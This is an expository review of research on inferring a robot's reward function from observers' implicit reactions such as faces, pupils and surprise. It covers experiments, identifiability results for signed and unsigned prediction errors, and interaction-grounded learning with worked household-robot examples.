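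Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods tended to follow good ones, most often beginning about 1.5 seconds after the event. Smiles made up a large share of all gestures but were not strongly linked to either good or bad preceding events. People may have smiled at the taxi's absurd detours as well as at its earnings. Several earlier systems had treated every smile as approval, which would have been a poor assumption here.

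Cui and colleagues also tried to predict other quantities from the faces, including the advantage of each action and a measure they called surprise. All of these models overfitted and did no better on new data than always guessing the average. The researchers suspect this happened because two neighbouring moments of video look almost the same, while the advantage can change completely from one step to the next. Nonzero rewards are usually further apart, so they were easier to predict.

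This failure is weak evidence about whether faces reflect surprise. The measure was an action's value if the taxi then followed its usual policy, minus its value if the taxi then acted optimally. No policy can do better than the optimal one, so the difference is never positive if both values are exact. The measure therefore could not represent a welcome surprise, and it did not depend on what the observer had predicted. Cui and colleagues say that changing expectations probably influence reactions, but that their model leaves them out.

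### A sorting robot and an informal live test

Fourteen of the observers also watched a real robot arm that was supposed to put aluminium cans into a recycling bin. It received +2 for a can and -1 for anything else, and the observers' pay again depended on its performance. Cui and colleagues used the network from the taxi game, simplified to classify each moment only as positive or not. They averaged its output over each whole movement and then across observers, and ranked eight movements by the resulting scores. Kendall's tau between this ranking and the true one was 0.70 (p = 0.034).

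This is promising because the network had learned from reactions to a cartoon taxi, not a robot arm. But the result depended on pooling the reactions of many people who had also supplied training data, and a household robot may have only one observer. The experiment also included no deliberate unexpected successes. The closest example may have been the highest-scoring movement, in which the robot turned to a red bottle and then to a can. If the can ended up in the bin, observers who had feared a mistake may have been relieved. The high score would then suggest that the network can recognize some welcome surprises as positive, though a single movement can't establish this.

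The team also let the taxi learn from an observer's live reactions. The software used them to update its estimate of the rewards, and the taxi followed the ranking that then seemed most likely. Because of the pandemic, the researchers tested this at home on ten unpaid friends who had not practised driving the taxi first. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi earned more than a random policy would have. Seven sessions ended with the software favouring a ranking that led to the best behaviour.

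In three sessions, the software's belief settled on both the correct ranking and the one that swapped the two kinds of crash. Confusing a roadblock with a parked car is fairly harmless for a taxi that mainly needs to find passengers, but a similar mistake would matter much more for a robot that had to choose between bumping into a chair and a child.

### Faces as error detectors

Other researchers have tried only to detect from a person's face that a robot has made an error, which is a narrower task than learning rewards. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2022), 23 people believed they were teaching a robot arm to unpack boxes of pasta, but the researchers had programmed its movements in advance. The arm placed the first box correctly and dropped the second. Everyone noticed the drop, but two people showed no visible reaction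 to it. Two others reacted every time the arm picked something up, even though they had practised with it beforehand.

Stiber and colleagues left these four people out of the training data. Among the rest, a visible reaction began half a second after the drop on average and lasted about 12 seconds. The software measured 17 action units, and all except brow lowering differed in strength between error and error-free moments. Brow lowering is the movement people might most readily take for displeasure. Cui and colleagues had found that frowns followed bad events, so the two experiments disagree. Perhaps people who watched the robot arm frowned in concentration even when it worked properly.

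The team tested the detector on each of the 19 people after training it on the others. It caught every drop, typically after about three seconds, but averaged 0.61 false alarms per trial. When they tested it on five new people who watched a robot sort pipes and make several kinds of mistake, it missed about a quarter of the errors.

Stiber and colleagues did not deliberately include unexpected successes, but their detector's false alarms suggest how it would respond to them. All of the false alarms came from people's reactions to other robot actions, such as placing an object correctly or working properly again after an error. A person who has just seen the robot fail has reason to doubt it, like the doubtful observer of the household robot, so their relief when it works again is a reaction to a somewhat unexpected success. Stiber and colleagues conclude that the detector cannot distinguish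 reactions to good and bad actions without more context, because it treats a large change from the person's usual face as a sign of an error.

For the two people who had reacted to every pick-up, the detector raised two false alarms per trial. It missed the drop for the two people who had shown no reaction. If a robot used these detections as penalties, it would learn to stop picking things up in front of the first two people and would receive no penalty for dropping boxes in front of the other two.

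### Bystanders who watch failures on video

Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, tested whether software could recognize reactions to errors in people who only watched videos. Thirty people saw ten videos of human failures, ten of robot failures, such as a robot falling over while playing soccer, and ten control videos without errors. They wore a neckband with infrared cameras pointed up at the chin and cheeks. Software used these images to reconstruct the expression of the whole face. A webcam also recorded the participants from the front.

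With usable data from 25 people, the best neckband model was 65.8% accurate on people not in its training data, compared with 60.6% for the best model using action units and other webcam features. About 58% of the recorded moments were neutral, so always answering "neutral" would have been right nearly as often as the webcam model. Training the neckband model on 5% of one person's data raised its accuracy on the rest of that person's data to 84.7%.

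The improvement suggests that people have individual ways of reacting, which a household robot could learn. But the measured improvement may be inflated, because the researchers chose the 5% at random. The model could have trained on one moment of a reaction and been tested on another moment from the same video. A stricter test would exclude all of a person's reactions to the test videos from training.

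The published description of the videos includes no category for unexpected successes, so the software could distinguish failures from footage in which nothing went wrong by detecting surprise or amusement. The failures had no consequences for the viewers, and some were probably funny. In a review of related research, *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (Bremers, Pabst and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that other people's embarrassing mistakes tend to amuse observers. A laugh at a robot that falls over may therefore be both a reliable sign of failure in these videos and a sign of pleasure. Adding videos of unexpected successes, such as a clumsy robot scoring a spectacular goal, would help show what the software had learned.

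Bremers and colleagues advise roboticists to treat such cues as signals that correlate with failure, without trying to work out what each cue means. This is sensible for building an error detector for a particular setting, but the correlation can depend on what people expect there. *When Success Is Surprising*, which studied whether children can use other people's surprise to judge competence, included surprised reactions to both successes and failures. It notes that a surprised face can reveal only what the observer believed beforehand, such as a teacher's low opinion of a student. If the student then does well, the teacher's surprise correlates with success.

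### Confusion that never reaches the face

Janssens and colleagues asked participants to judge what counted as a bad event, whereas the experiments with the taxi, the robot arm and the videos relied on the researchers' own definition. Forty participants each had six conversations about recipes with Furhat, a robot with a projected human-like face. The robot followed a script in which it sometimes interrupted, said too much, said too little or made an irrelevant comment. After replying to each utterance, the participant pressed a button to report whether it had been a mistake or unsuitable for the conversation.

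This gave 2,600 short exchanges, of which participants marked 27.2% as mistakes. Janssens and colleagues trained several models to detect these mistakes from video of the participant. The best model scored 0.48 (chance is 0.5) on the ranking measure that Xu and colleagues used for error potentials.

To check whether the method was at fault, they collected 139 short clips from the internet in which people looked either obviously confused or neutral. The same kind of model reached 0.78 on these, so it could learn to recognize exaggerated confusion. Its accuracy was 69.7%, about the same as always answering "confused" would have achieved, because about 70% of the clips showed confusion.

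People did no better with the real conversations. Seventeen raters watched 20 exchanges without sound and judged 56% of them correctly, although always answering "no mistake" would have been right for 70%. They recognized only half of the mistakes, and they agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. The participants had noticed these mistakes and pressed a button to report them, but the raters could not reliably tell this from their faces and posture.

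Janssens and colleagues suggest several reasons. The participants probably expected the robot to make mistakes, and the mistakes had no real consequences for them. Having a button may also have made it less necessary to show anything. Expecting mistakes would cause the same problem as with error potentials, where an observer who sees a failure coming may hardly respond to it. The script contained no unexpectedly good remarks, so the experiment cannot show whether pleasant surprise would have been easier to see. Janssens and colleagues propose that robots should prompt people for feedback when they need it. Asking whether the last instruction made sense is less convenient than relying on implicit reactions, but it can reveal mistakes that listeners didn't frown at because they were polite or used to robots.

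## Which reward functions can be recovered from reactions that mix value and surprise

Much of the uncertainty about brain signals, pupils and faces comes from noise, weak responses and small experiments, and better sensors and more data would reduce it. But they can't be used to distinguish two reward functions that make an observer react in exactly the same way. It therefore helps to consider what a decoder could recover from one kind of reaction, with no noise and unlimited data.

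Which reward functions can be recovered depends mainly on what the decoder's designer knows about the observer's expectations. A signed prediction error of +0.2 could mean that an outcome worth +1 followed an expected value of +0.8, or that an outcome worth -1 followed an expected value of -1.2. If the expected value before each event could be any number, every reward function would fit every set of reactions, because one could always set the expectation to the proposed reward minus the recorded error.

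*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for people who compare pairs of options. If their answers depend on how attentive they are and what they choose by default, as well as on how good the options are, then any reward function can explain any pattern of answers, because suitable defaults can account for whatever the reward function does not. More answers of the same kind, or a larger neural network, would not identify the reward function. Recovering a reward function from reactions likewise requires some limit on what the observer may have expected.

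### When ambiguity is harmless

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write the data that a learner would see with unlimited observations as f(R), where R is the true reward function. The ambiguity set then contains every R′ for which f(R′) = f(R). If g(R) is what the designer wants to compute, such as the best policies, the ambiguity is harmless when

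f(R′) = f(R) always implies g(R′) = g(R)

A decoder that receives only the size of d cannot answer any question about the reward that the size leaves open, however sophisticated it is, because anything computed from data is at least as ambiguous as the data.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines identifiability using data that is exhaustive as well as unlimited. If nobody ever sees the household robot carry a hot pan, a learner cannot infer anything about pans from people's reactions to cups, however many there are.

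Ambiguity about the reward function can be harmless in one home but harmful in another. The robot can carry a cup through the hallway, where it succeeds nine times in ten, or over the kitchen step, where it succeeds half the time. Suppose we can learn only the average reward of each route from the data, which is +0.8 for the hallway and 0 for the kitchen. The true reward function, which gives +1 for a hallway delivery and -1 for a breakage there, fits the data, but so does a false one that gives -1 for the delivery and +17 for the breakage. Under both, the hallway is the better route. But if the owners lay a carpet and cups stop breaking in the hallway, that route's average reward under the false function falls to -1, and a robot using that function switches to the kitchen.

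Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general when rewards can depend on the result of an action. If the probabilities of an action's results differ from those in training, data that reveal only averages put no limit on the average reward the learned function assigns to that action.

Their framework covers demonstrations and comparisons, not bodily reactions. The uncited results below come from applying the framework to reactions by direct calculation.

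### Expectations that depend only on the situation

Suppose the observer has a fixed idea of how good each situation is and reacts when things turn out better or worse than that. If an action takes the robot from situation s to situation s′ and earns a reward r, the signed prediction error is

d = r + γV(s′) - V(s)

where V is the observer's value function and γ discounts the future. The formula includes V(s′) because an observer who sees the robot turn into the safe hallway can be pleased before any cup arrives.

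The observer's signed errors are the true rewards after potential-based shaping, a way of adding rewards to speed up learning without changing what the agent should learn. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that adding γΦ(s′) - Φ(s) to the reward leaves the best policies unchanged, where Φ, called the potential, is any function that gives each situation a number. Here the potential is V, so software can treat the errors as rewards and still find the best policies.

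In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides about the proof, Klassen (2016) explains that shaping lowers the value of every action in situation s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the order of the actions stays the same. The gap between a nearly optimal policy and the best one also stays the same.

Suppose the observer values the robot's starting point at +0.4, the hallway at +0.8 and the kitchen step at 0, and does not discount the future:

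| What happens | Reaction to the route | Reaction to the outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, cup delivered | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Hallway, cup broken | +0.4 | -1.8 | -1.4 |
| Kitchen, cup delivered | -0.4 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Kitchen, cup broken | -0.4 | -1.0 | -1.4 |

Each total is the robot's reward minus 0.4. An observer who becomes more hopeful when the robot enters the hallway is less pleased by the delivery, and the two changes cancel. They cancel even if the observer's values are inaccurate. If the observer valued the hallway at -0.5, the reactions to a hallway delivery would be -0.9 and +1.5, which still add up to +0.6.

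This is as much as ideal comparisons could provide. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) considers people who choose between two sequences of events, and who are more likely to pick one the more its total reward exceeds the other's. Unlimited choices would reveal each sequence's total reward up to a constant, which does not affect the best policy. If every attempt starts in the same situation, signed reactions to every step would reveal the same thing without asking anyone to compare sequences.

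However, the decoder must detect bad surprises as well as good ones. In a 1998 experiment cited by Klassen, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalize it for driving away, so it drove in circles around its starting point. A decoder that detected only good surprises would create the same problem, because the robot would receive +0.4 each time it entered the hallway and lose nothing when it backed out. Ng and colleagues show that shaping with a potential and multiplying all rewards by a positive number are the only changes sure to preserve the best policies when nothing more is known about the task.

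The cancellation also requires that the observer expects nothing more when the recording ends. Suppose the robot delivers the cup and turns towards the kettle just as the sensors switch off. The total would still include the observer's hope of tea, and if the tea never came, the recording would miss the disappointment that would have cancelled it.

How people discount the future could also cause trouble. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe someone who can pay 1 for a gym membership, endure a workout worth -16 and then enjoy benefits worth 30. This person uses a form of hyperbolic discounting, which fits human choices better than the usual exponential kind, and divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before paying, they value the workout and its benefits at -16/2 + 30/3 = +2. After paying,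 they value the same plan at -16 + 30/2 = -1, although nothing unexpected has happened.

Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of such people is not enough to identify the best policy. Their proof is about actions, not reactions. But if an observer discounted in this way, the hope at the end of one step might not match the expectation at the start of the next, in which case the two would no longer cancel.

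### Expectations about each action

In the table, only the reactions to the route show which route is better. The reactions to the outcome average 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (-1.8) = 0 for the hallway and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (-1) = 0 for the kitchen. A decoder that missed the reactions to the route would find no difference between the two routes.

The same thing happens if the robot announces its route in advance and the observer has learned what each route yields. The observer then expects that route's average reward, so the signed error averages zero for every route, good or bad. Unlimited data would not help, because adding 5 to the reward for every outcome in the kitchen would not change any reaction. A large enough addition can make any route the best one, so the reactions cannot be used to identify the best route. If each route always had the same outcome, the observer would never be surprised,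 and the reactions would contain no information about the reward.

Individual reactions can still be useful. In the hallway, the reaction to a delivered cup is 2 higher than the reaction to a broken one, which equals the difference in reward. If the designer knows that the reward depends only on whether the cup is delivered or broken, they can tell from this difference and the two success rates that the hallway is better. A decoder should therefore record which outcome caused each reaction instead of storing only an average for each action.

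Some learning methods assume that the observer judges actions against what the agent usually does. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) introduced one called COACH, which treats human feedback as the advantage of an action. The reactions to the route in the table, +0.4 and -0.4, are the advantages for a robot that takes each route half the time. If the robot later takes the hallway nine times in ten, the value of the starting point is 0.72, and the advantages become +0.08 and -0.72.

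These average zero when weighted by how often the robot takes each route. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses this fact to prove that a version of COACH converges with such feedback. Praise for the hallway fades as the robot adopts it, but criticism of the kitchen grows stronger, so the order of the routes is still clear. COACH can handle the fading because, as Poole and Lee explain, it uses the feedback in place of the advantage and does not add it up like a reward.

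Pooling reactions from different stages would be a mistake, though. Suppose an observer values the starting point at -0.8 at first and at +0.8 after watching the robot for a month. Early trips through the kitchen, worth 0 on average, would draw an average total reaction of +0.8, while late trips through the hallway, worth +0.8, would draw an average of 0. Software that compared these reactions would choose the kitchen, even though the hallway is worth more.

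### The size of the error without its sign

Pupil dilation in the card game depended on how surprising the result was, with no detectable difference between wins and losses. Suppose a reaction gives exactly the size of d, the difference between the reward and its expected value m. A designer who knows m can then narrow the reward to either m + |d| or m - |d|. For the confident observer, who expects +0.8, a success could be worth 1.0 or 0.6, and a failure could be worth 2.6 or -1.0.

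The robot succeeds nine times in ten and these values must average 0.8, which leaves two combinations. Either success is worth 1.0 and failure -1.0, or success is worth 0.6 and failure 2.6. The second combination is false and replaces every true reward r with 2m - r, its mirror image around the expected value m. The mirror image always has the same average and the same error sizes, so an observer with one accurate expectation can never rule it out.

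A different expectation can. The doubtful observer expects -0.8 and has an error of size 1.8 after a success, so for that person the success is worth 1.0 or -2.6. Only 1.0 fits both observers. If m₁ and m₂ are two known expected values for the same outcome, and d₁ and d₂ are the errors that follow, then squaring the errors and subtracting gives

r = (m₁ + m₂)/2 + (d₁² - d₂²) / (2(m₂ - m₁))

With the doubtful observer's squared error first, this is 0 + (3.24 - 0.04)/3.2 = 1 for a success and 0 + (0.04 - 3.24)/3.2 = -1 for a failure. The signs of the errors aren't needed because the errors are squared.

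Mathematicians call a more general version of this problem phase retrieval: recovering a signal from the sizes of measurements without their signs. In *Phase Retrieval From the Magnitudes of Affine Linear Measurements*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2016) prove that when a known amount is added to each measurement, recovering n unknown real numbers takes at least 2n measurements, and almost any 2n are enough. Here the reward is the only unknown number and the expected values are the known amounts, so two measurements are enough.

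If the strength of the person's reactions is also unknown, a third expectation is needed. Suppose the recorded reaction is G × |d|, where the gain G is the same for every event. Reactions of 1.8 from the doubtful observer and 0.2 from the confident one could mean that a success is worth 1 and the gain is 1, or that it is worth 0.64 and the gain is 1.25. Someone who expects a reward of 0 would distinguish the two cases, because their reaction would be 1 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Gao and colleagues recall that ordinary phase retrieval takes 2n - 1 measurements, which is three here because there are two unknown numbers, the gain and the gain times the reward.

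If one plots the square of the reaction against the expected value, the points form a parabola that touches zero where the expected value equals the reward, because the outcome then causes no surprise. Three points determine the parabola, whatever its steepness, and therefore the reward.

The method requires knowing the expected values in units of reward, not just the probabilities. At any given probability of success, an observer who values failure at +1 and success at -1 has errors of the same size as one with the opposite values. The figures of +0.8 and -0.8 for the two observers depend on success being worth +1, which the decoder was supposed to determine.

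To recover an outcome's value from surprise, the decoder needs the person to have expected something of known value. If a person expects a $5 voucher but gets a clean kitchen, their surprise would reflect the difference in value. If the same person expected a $20 voucher on another day and again got a clean kitchen, the decoder could work out the clean kitchen's value from the two reactions, provided that the person's wishes had not changed and the decoder had the vouchers' values right.

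This use of several expectations resembles a remedy for ambiguity in learning from behaviour. Skalse and colleagues show that if neither of two data sources contains all the information in the other, combining them reduces the ambiguity, and they suggest collecting data in several environments. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies this idea to an agent whose choices create different environments for the person it is learning from. A robot that varies how optimistic its owner is would do something similar.

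A small mistake about what observers expect can cause a large error in the recovered reward. Suppose the designer assumes that two observers expect 0.7 and 0.8, but the first actually expects 0.75. After a failure, the formula gives a reward of about -0.14 instead of -1. If the assumed expectations are -0.8 and 0.8, and the first observer actually expects -0.75, the same mistake of 0.05 gives a reward of about -0.99. The error grows without limit as the two assumed expectations get closer together.

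In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) construct small errors in the model of a person's behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identify reasonable assumptions under which the reward error stays in proportion to the model error. Here, keeping the expectations far apart also keeps the two errors in proportion.

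### Signed and unsigned error in one reaction

Many reactions probably respond to both the direction and the size of the error. A simple model is

y = a × d + b × |d|

where y is the recorded reaction, a is the weight of the signed error and b is the weight of the unsigned error. After outcomes that are better than expected, y is (a + b) × d, and after worse ones it is (a - b) × d. Each value of y corresponds to a single value of d only if a + b and a - b have the same sign, which requires the absolute value of a to be greater than that of b. The household robot shows the difference:

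| Case | d | y if a = 1 and b = 0.5 | y if a = 0.5 and b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected success | +1.8 | +2.7 | +2.7 |
| Expected success | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Expected failure | -0.2 | -0.1 | +0.1 |
| Unexpected failure | -1.8 | -0.9 | +0.9 |

Successes raise the signal and failures lower it if the signed error has the larger weight. When the unsigned error has the larger weight, an unexpected failure scores 0.9 and an expected success 0.3. Software that treated stronger reactions as approval would then conclude that the confident observer wanted the robot to fail. The decoder could not correct this mistake from that reaction alone, because d = +0.6 would also produce a score of 0.9.

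If Hoy, Steiner and Knight are right that bad surprises lower the voltage at the scalp and good surprises raise it, the combined signal meets the condition even if one response is much stronger than the other. Pupil dilation probably does not meet it, because it increased after both surprising wins and surprising losses.

The weight b could also be negative. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* notes that experiments on perception link successful prediction to positive feelings. An observer might therefore enjoy having correctly predicted the robot's failure. If a is 0.5 and b is -1, an expected failure scores -0.3 and an unexpected success scores -0.9, so the success looks worse than the failure.

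Even when a is large enough, the software should convert each reaction into d before averaging, which requires knowing a and b. For example, if an observer has learned what each route yields, averaging the raw reactions for each route cancels the signed errors and leaves only b times the average size of the error. That size is 0.36 in the hallway and 1 in the kitchen. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the average reactions are 0.18 and 0.5, so the kitchen looks better only because its outcomes are harder to predict.

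The unsigned part also prevents the cancellation in potential-based shaping. If the robot enters the hallway and backs out, the signed errors of +0.4 and -0.4 sum to zero, but their sizes sum to 0.8. An agent trained on the raw reactions could gain or lose that amount each time it repeats the trip, depending on the sign of b.

### Surprise at the agent's choices

Surprisal depends only on probabilities, so whether it reveals anything about reward depends on how the observer makes predictions. An observer who predicts by counting how often the robot has taken each route will be surprised by an unusual route, whatever its reward. Two such observers who have seen the same trips would show the same surprisal even if they wanted opposite things, so the ambiguity set contains every possible reward function.

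Surprisal becomes informative if the observer expects the robot to pursue what the observer wants. Suppose the observer thinks the robot usually picks good actions but sometimes makes mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. A common model of such a noisily optimal agent makes the probability of action a in situation s proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a)), where Q is the value of the action and β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. Taking the natural logarithm gives

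surprisal of the action = β × (V(s) - Q(s, a))

where V(s) = (1/β) × log(sum of exp(β × Q(s, a′)) over all actions a′) is a "soft" value of the situation, slightly higher than the value of the best action. In tasks with several steps, Q is also a soft value, which takes into account that the agent will keep choosing noisily. An action is more surprising the further it falls short of what the observer wanted.

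A robot rewarded with minus this observer's surprisal would have the same best policy as one that received the true reward. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that the logarithm of a noisily optimal agent's action probabilities, which is minus the surprisal, can stand in for its reward function. Apart from the overall scale, it differs from the true reward only by potential-based shaping, so it ranks all policies in the same way.

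The observer's surprise at the robot's actions thus reveals as much about the reward as the imagined robot's behaviour would. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that such behaviour identifies a reward function only up to a potential that depends on the situation. The scale is also unknown, because doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling β. Van der Laan and colleagues show that one more assumption removes the rest of the ambiguity. For example, one can assume that a particular action, such as standing still, is worth nothing in every situation. They warn that comparisons between policies may not carry over if the discounting or the effects of actions change.

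The result applies only to surprise at what the agent chooses. The surprisal of a cup slipping on a wet floor depends on the floor. In the driving experiment where a car ahead braked without warning, the other car surprised the drivers, so the theorem would not justify the penalty.

Even with the right kind of surprise, the decoder recovers the goal that the observer attributes to the robot, which may differ from what the observer wants. Someone who thinks the manufacturer designed a robot vacuum to save its battery will be surprised when it goes back over a dirty corner. The decoder would recover a reward for saving battery power from that person's surprisal, although the person would prefer a clean floor.

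It is more misleading still if the observer expects incompetence. Suppose the robot has to choose between the hallway, worth +0.8, and the kitchen, worth 0, and the decoder assumes that the observer expects a noisily optimal robot with a β of 2. The inferred difference depends on what the observer really expects:

| Robot the observer expects | Predicted chance of hallway | Surprisal of hallway | Surprisal of kitchen | Inferred value of hallway minus kitchen |
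|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually chooses well | 83% | 0.27 bits | 2.57 bits | +0.8 |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| Usually chooses badly | 17% | 2.57 bits | 0.27 bits | -0.8 |

All three observers want the cup to arrive, but the decoder is correct only for the one who expects a competent robot. The observer who expects random choices gives the decoder no information. The one who expects bad choices is surprised when the robot takes the safer route, and the decoder infers the opposite of what that person wants.

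More reactions could not correct this, because in this choice an observer who wants deliveries and expects bad decisions predicts the same probabilities as one who wants breakages and expects good decisions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a related result by Armstrong and Mindermann about learning a person's reward function and way of making decisions together from one stream of behaviour. If the learning method favours the simplest overall explanation, some of the explanations open to it will always be badly wrong. The paper also cites experiments by Chan and others in which a wrong model of the person led to large errors in the inferred reward, though a more accurate model reduced them.

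People may also expect different levels of competence in different tasks. An observer who trusts the robot with cups but has seen it overwater the plants may be surprised by both a broken cup and a properly watered fern. A decoder that assumes people always expect competence would learn the correct reward for carrying cups but the reverse of the correct reward for watering plants, and testing it only on cups would not reveal the error.

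## Learning what reactions mean without labels

The decoders described so far all required someone to know in advance what part of the data meant, such as which moves in a game were wrong. The owner of a household robot is unlikely to supply this. In interaction-grounded learning, a machine tries to work out what reactions mean by acting and observing how the reactions change. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea with the example of a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user's signals.

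### A reward that the learner never sees

In each round, the learner observes a context x, such as a picture of the room, and picks an action a. It then receives a feedback vector y, a list of numbers that might describe an EEG recording or a face. The action also earns a reward r, 1 for success and 0 for failure, which the learner never sees. Using only x, a and y, it has to learn a policy that succeeds as often as possible. It also learns a decoder ψ that turns each reaction into a number from 0 to 1.

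Xie and colleagues assume that the feedback contains information about the reward, and that it depends on the context and action only through the reward. In symbols, the second assumption is

x, a ⊥ y | r

which means that if we know r, then x and a tell us nothing more about y. Someone watching the household robot would react to a delivered cup in the same range of ways whichever route the robot took, and however likely a delivery had seemed. They also assume that random actions seldom succeed.

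### Ranking policies with a hidden reward

Let V(π) be the success rate of a policy π, and let p₁ and p₀ be the decoder's average output after successes and after failures. The decoder's average output under the policy is then

V(π) × p₁ + (1 - V(π)) × p₀

Subtracting the same expression for a bad policy, such as one that acts at random, gives

decoded advantage over the bad policy = (V(π) - V(bad)) × (p₁ - p₀)

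The learner can calculate the left side from reactions alone. Both factors on the right are unknown, but the second is the same for every policy because reactions depend only on the reward. So even a crude decoder is useful. If its output averages 0.6 after successes and 0.4 after failures, every policy's decoded advantage is a fifth of its true advantage, and the best policy still ranks first. A more accurate decoder mainly reduces the data needed.

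The learner searches for the policy and decoder that together give the largest decoded advantage. Two negative numbers also have a positive product, though. A backwards decoder, which outputs 1 after failures and 0 after successes, gives a positive score to a policy that always fails. Such a pair can score at most V(bad), while a perfect decoder and a perfect policy score 1 - V(bad). If one action in ten is right, the scores are 0.1 and 0.9, so the correct pair wins easily. If one action in two is right, both pairs score 0.5 and the learner cannot tell them apart. The formal version of the assumption about random actions is therefore

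(V(best) - V(bad)) × (largest possible p₁ - p₀) ≥ V(bad) + η

for some η greater than zero.

Xie and colleagues' algorithm, E2G, starts with a period of purely random actions and stores the context, action and feedback from each round. With K possible actions, it then looks for the policy and decoder that maximize the average of

K × ψ(y) × π(a|x) - ψ(y)

over the stored rounds, where π(a|x) is the probability that the policy takes action a in context x. The factor K makes up for the fact that random behaviour includes each action only once in K rounds on average. After that, E2G follows the best policy it has found, with an occasional random action to gather more data. These random actions become rarer over time, and the average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero.

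Xie and colleagues tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits. The learner saw a digit and guessed what it was. It then received a picture of a one if the guess was right and a zero if it was wrong, with no indication that a one was good. After 60,000 random guesses, it recognized 82.2% of digits. A similar model reached 85.6% when it was told whether each guess was right, and 90.6% when it had the correct answer for every picture.

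The learner therefore lost little by having to work out the reward. But the experiment was designed to satisfy the assumptions. Random guesses were right one time in ten, and the picture that followed a correct guess did not depend on which digit the learner had seen or guessed.

### When the observer saw it coming

The factor p₁ - p₀ can differ between policies when reactions depend on what the observer expected from the situation and the action.

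Suppose the household robot has ten routes to choose from. The hallway still succeeds 90% of the time and the kitchen step 50%, while the other eight routes end at closed doors and never succeed. A robot that picks routes at random succeeds 14% of the time, which is rare enough for the method. The learner's only feedback is whether the observer smiles.

If the observer smiles after 80% of deliveries and 10% of failures on every route, the identity holds. But suppose the observer has come to expect deliveries through the hallway and smiles at only 20% of them, while everything else stays the same:

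| Policy | True advantage over random | Decoded advantage, equal smiles | Decoded advantage, fewer smiles at expected deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hallway | 0.76 | 0.532 | 0.046 |
| Always kitchen | 0.36 | 0.252 | 0.306 |

If people smile as often at expected deliveries as at unexpected ones, each decoded advantage is 0.7 times the true one. If they smile less often at expected deliveries, the factor is 0.06 for the hallway and 0.85 for the kitchen, so the learner ranks the kitchen first. The learner could also treat the absence of a smile as success, but then no policy scores more than 0.044. It therefore chooses the kitchen and delivers half the cups instead of nine in ten, however much data it collects.

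Expectations also change as the robot improves. Xie and colleagues assume a stationary environment, which here requires the observer to keep reacting in the same way. At first, almost every attempt fails, so a delivery surprises the observer. Once the robot mostly follows a good policy, the observer is surprised by the failures that its occasional random actions cause. E2G learns from the random actions of both periods together, so a startled look could mean success in some of its data and failure in the rest.

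Xie and colleagues suggest a possible way to handle feedback that depends on the context and action. Researchers who analyse brain signals often use regression to estimate the part of a signal that the experimental conditions explain, then subtract it and analyse what remains. This could remove the effects of lighting or the previous trial, which influence the recording but not the reward.

Subtracting everything that the context and action explain would remove too much, because the context and action also determine how likely the robot is to succeed. In the case with unequal smiles, the observer smiles on 19% of hallway trips and 45% of kitchen trips. After the subtraction, both averages are zero, so the learner cannot rank the routes. The subtraction also doesn't make the reactions equally strong, since a delivery still raises the chance of a smile by 10 percentage points in the hallway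 and by 70 in the kitchen. Removing only the effect of expectation would require a separate measure of what the observer expected.

### Surprised or not, pleased or not

Xie and colleagues prove that no clustering program can teach the robot every task, even with unlimited data. Such a program would sort the reactions into two natural groups, and the robot would then be trained to produce the good group. Their proof uses ten versions of the digit task. In the first, a correct guess produces a picture of a zero, and a wrong guess produces a picture of one of the other nine digits, chosen at random. In the second, a one marks a correct guess, and so on up to nine.

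Random guesses are right a tenth of the time, so the digit that marks success makes up a tenth of the feedback. The feedback on wrong guesses is spread evenly over the other nine digits, so each of those also makes up a tenth. The feedback therefore has the same distribution in all ten tasks, and a program that uses only the feedback must produce the same decoder for all of them. In one of the tasks, the digit that this decoder scores lowest marks success, and a policy trained on the decoder's output never succeeds in that task. E2G can solve all ten because it also uses which guess followed which picture.

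Human reactions can also be grouped in more than one way. For the household robot's two observers, "surprised or not" divides the four cases as evenly as "pleased or not". A clustering program might well group the reactions by surprise, since a startled face or a widened pupil can be easier to detect than mild approval.

Including the context and action doesn't always resolve this, because surprise depends on them too. Suppose the observer smiles at every delivery and at nothing else, and gasps whenever the robot carries a cup over the kitchen step, whether or not the cup arrives. If a smile counts as success, the best policy is to take the hallway, with a decoded advantage of 0.90 - 0.14 = 0.76, but if a gasp does, it is to take the kitchen, with a decoded advantage of 1.00 - 0.10 = 0.90. E2G picks the pair with the higher score, so the robot learns to go through the kitchen because that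 makes the observer gasp.

The method looks for a reaction that is rare under random behaviour but common under some other policy. If random actions seldom succeed, a reaction to success fits that description, but so does alarm at one unusual action. The method works even worse on easy tasks. Suppose nine of ten ways to put down a cup are safe and the tenth breaks it. A decoder that treats the startle at a breakage as success scores 0.9 and the correct decoder scores 0.1, so the robot learns to break cups.

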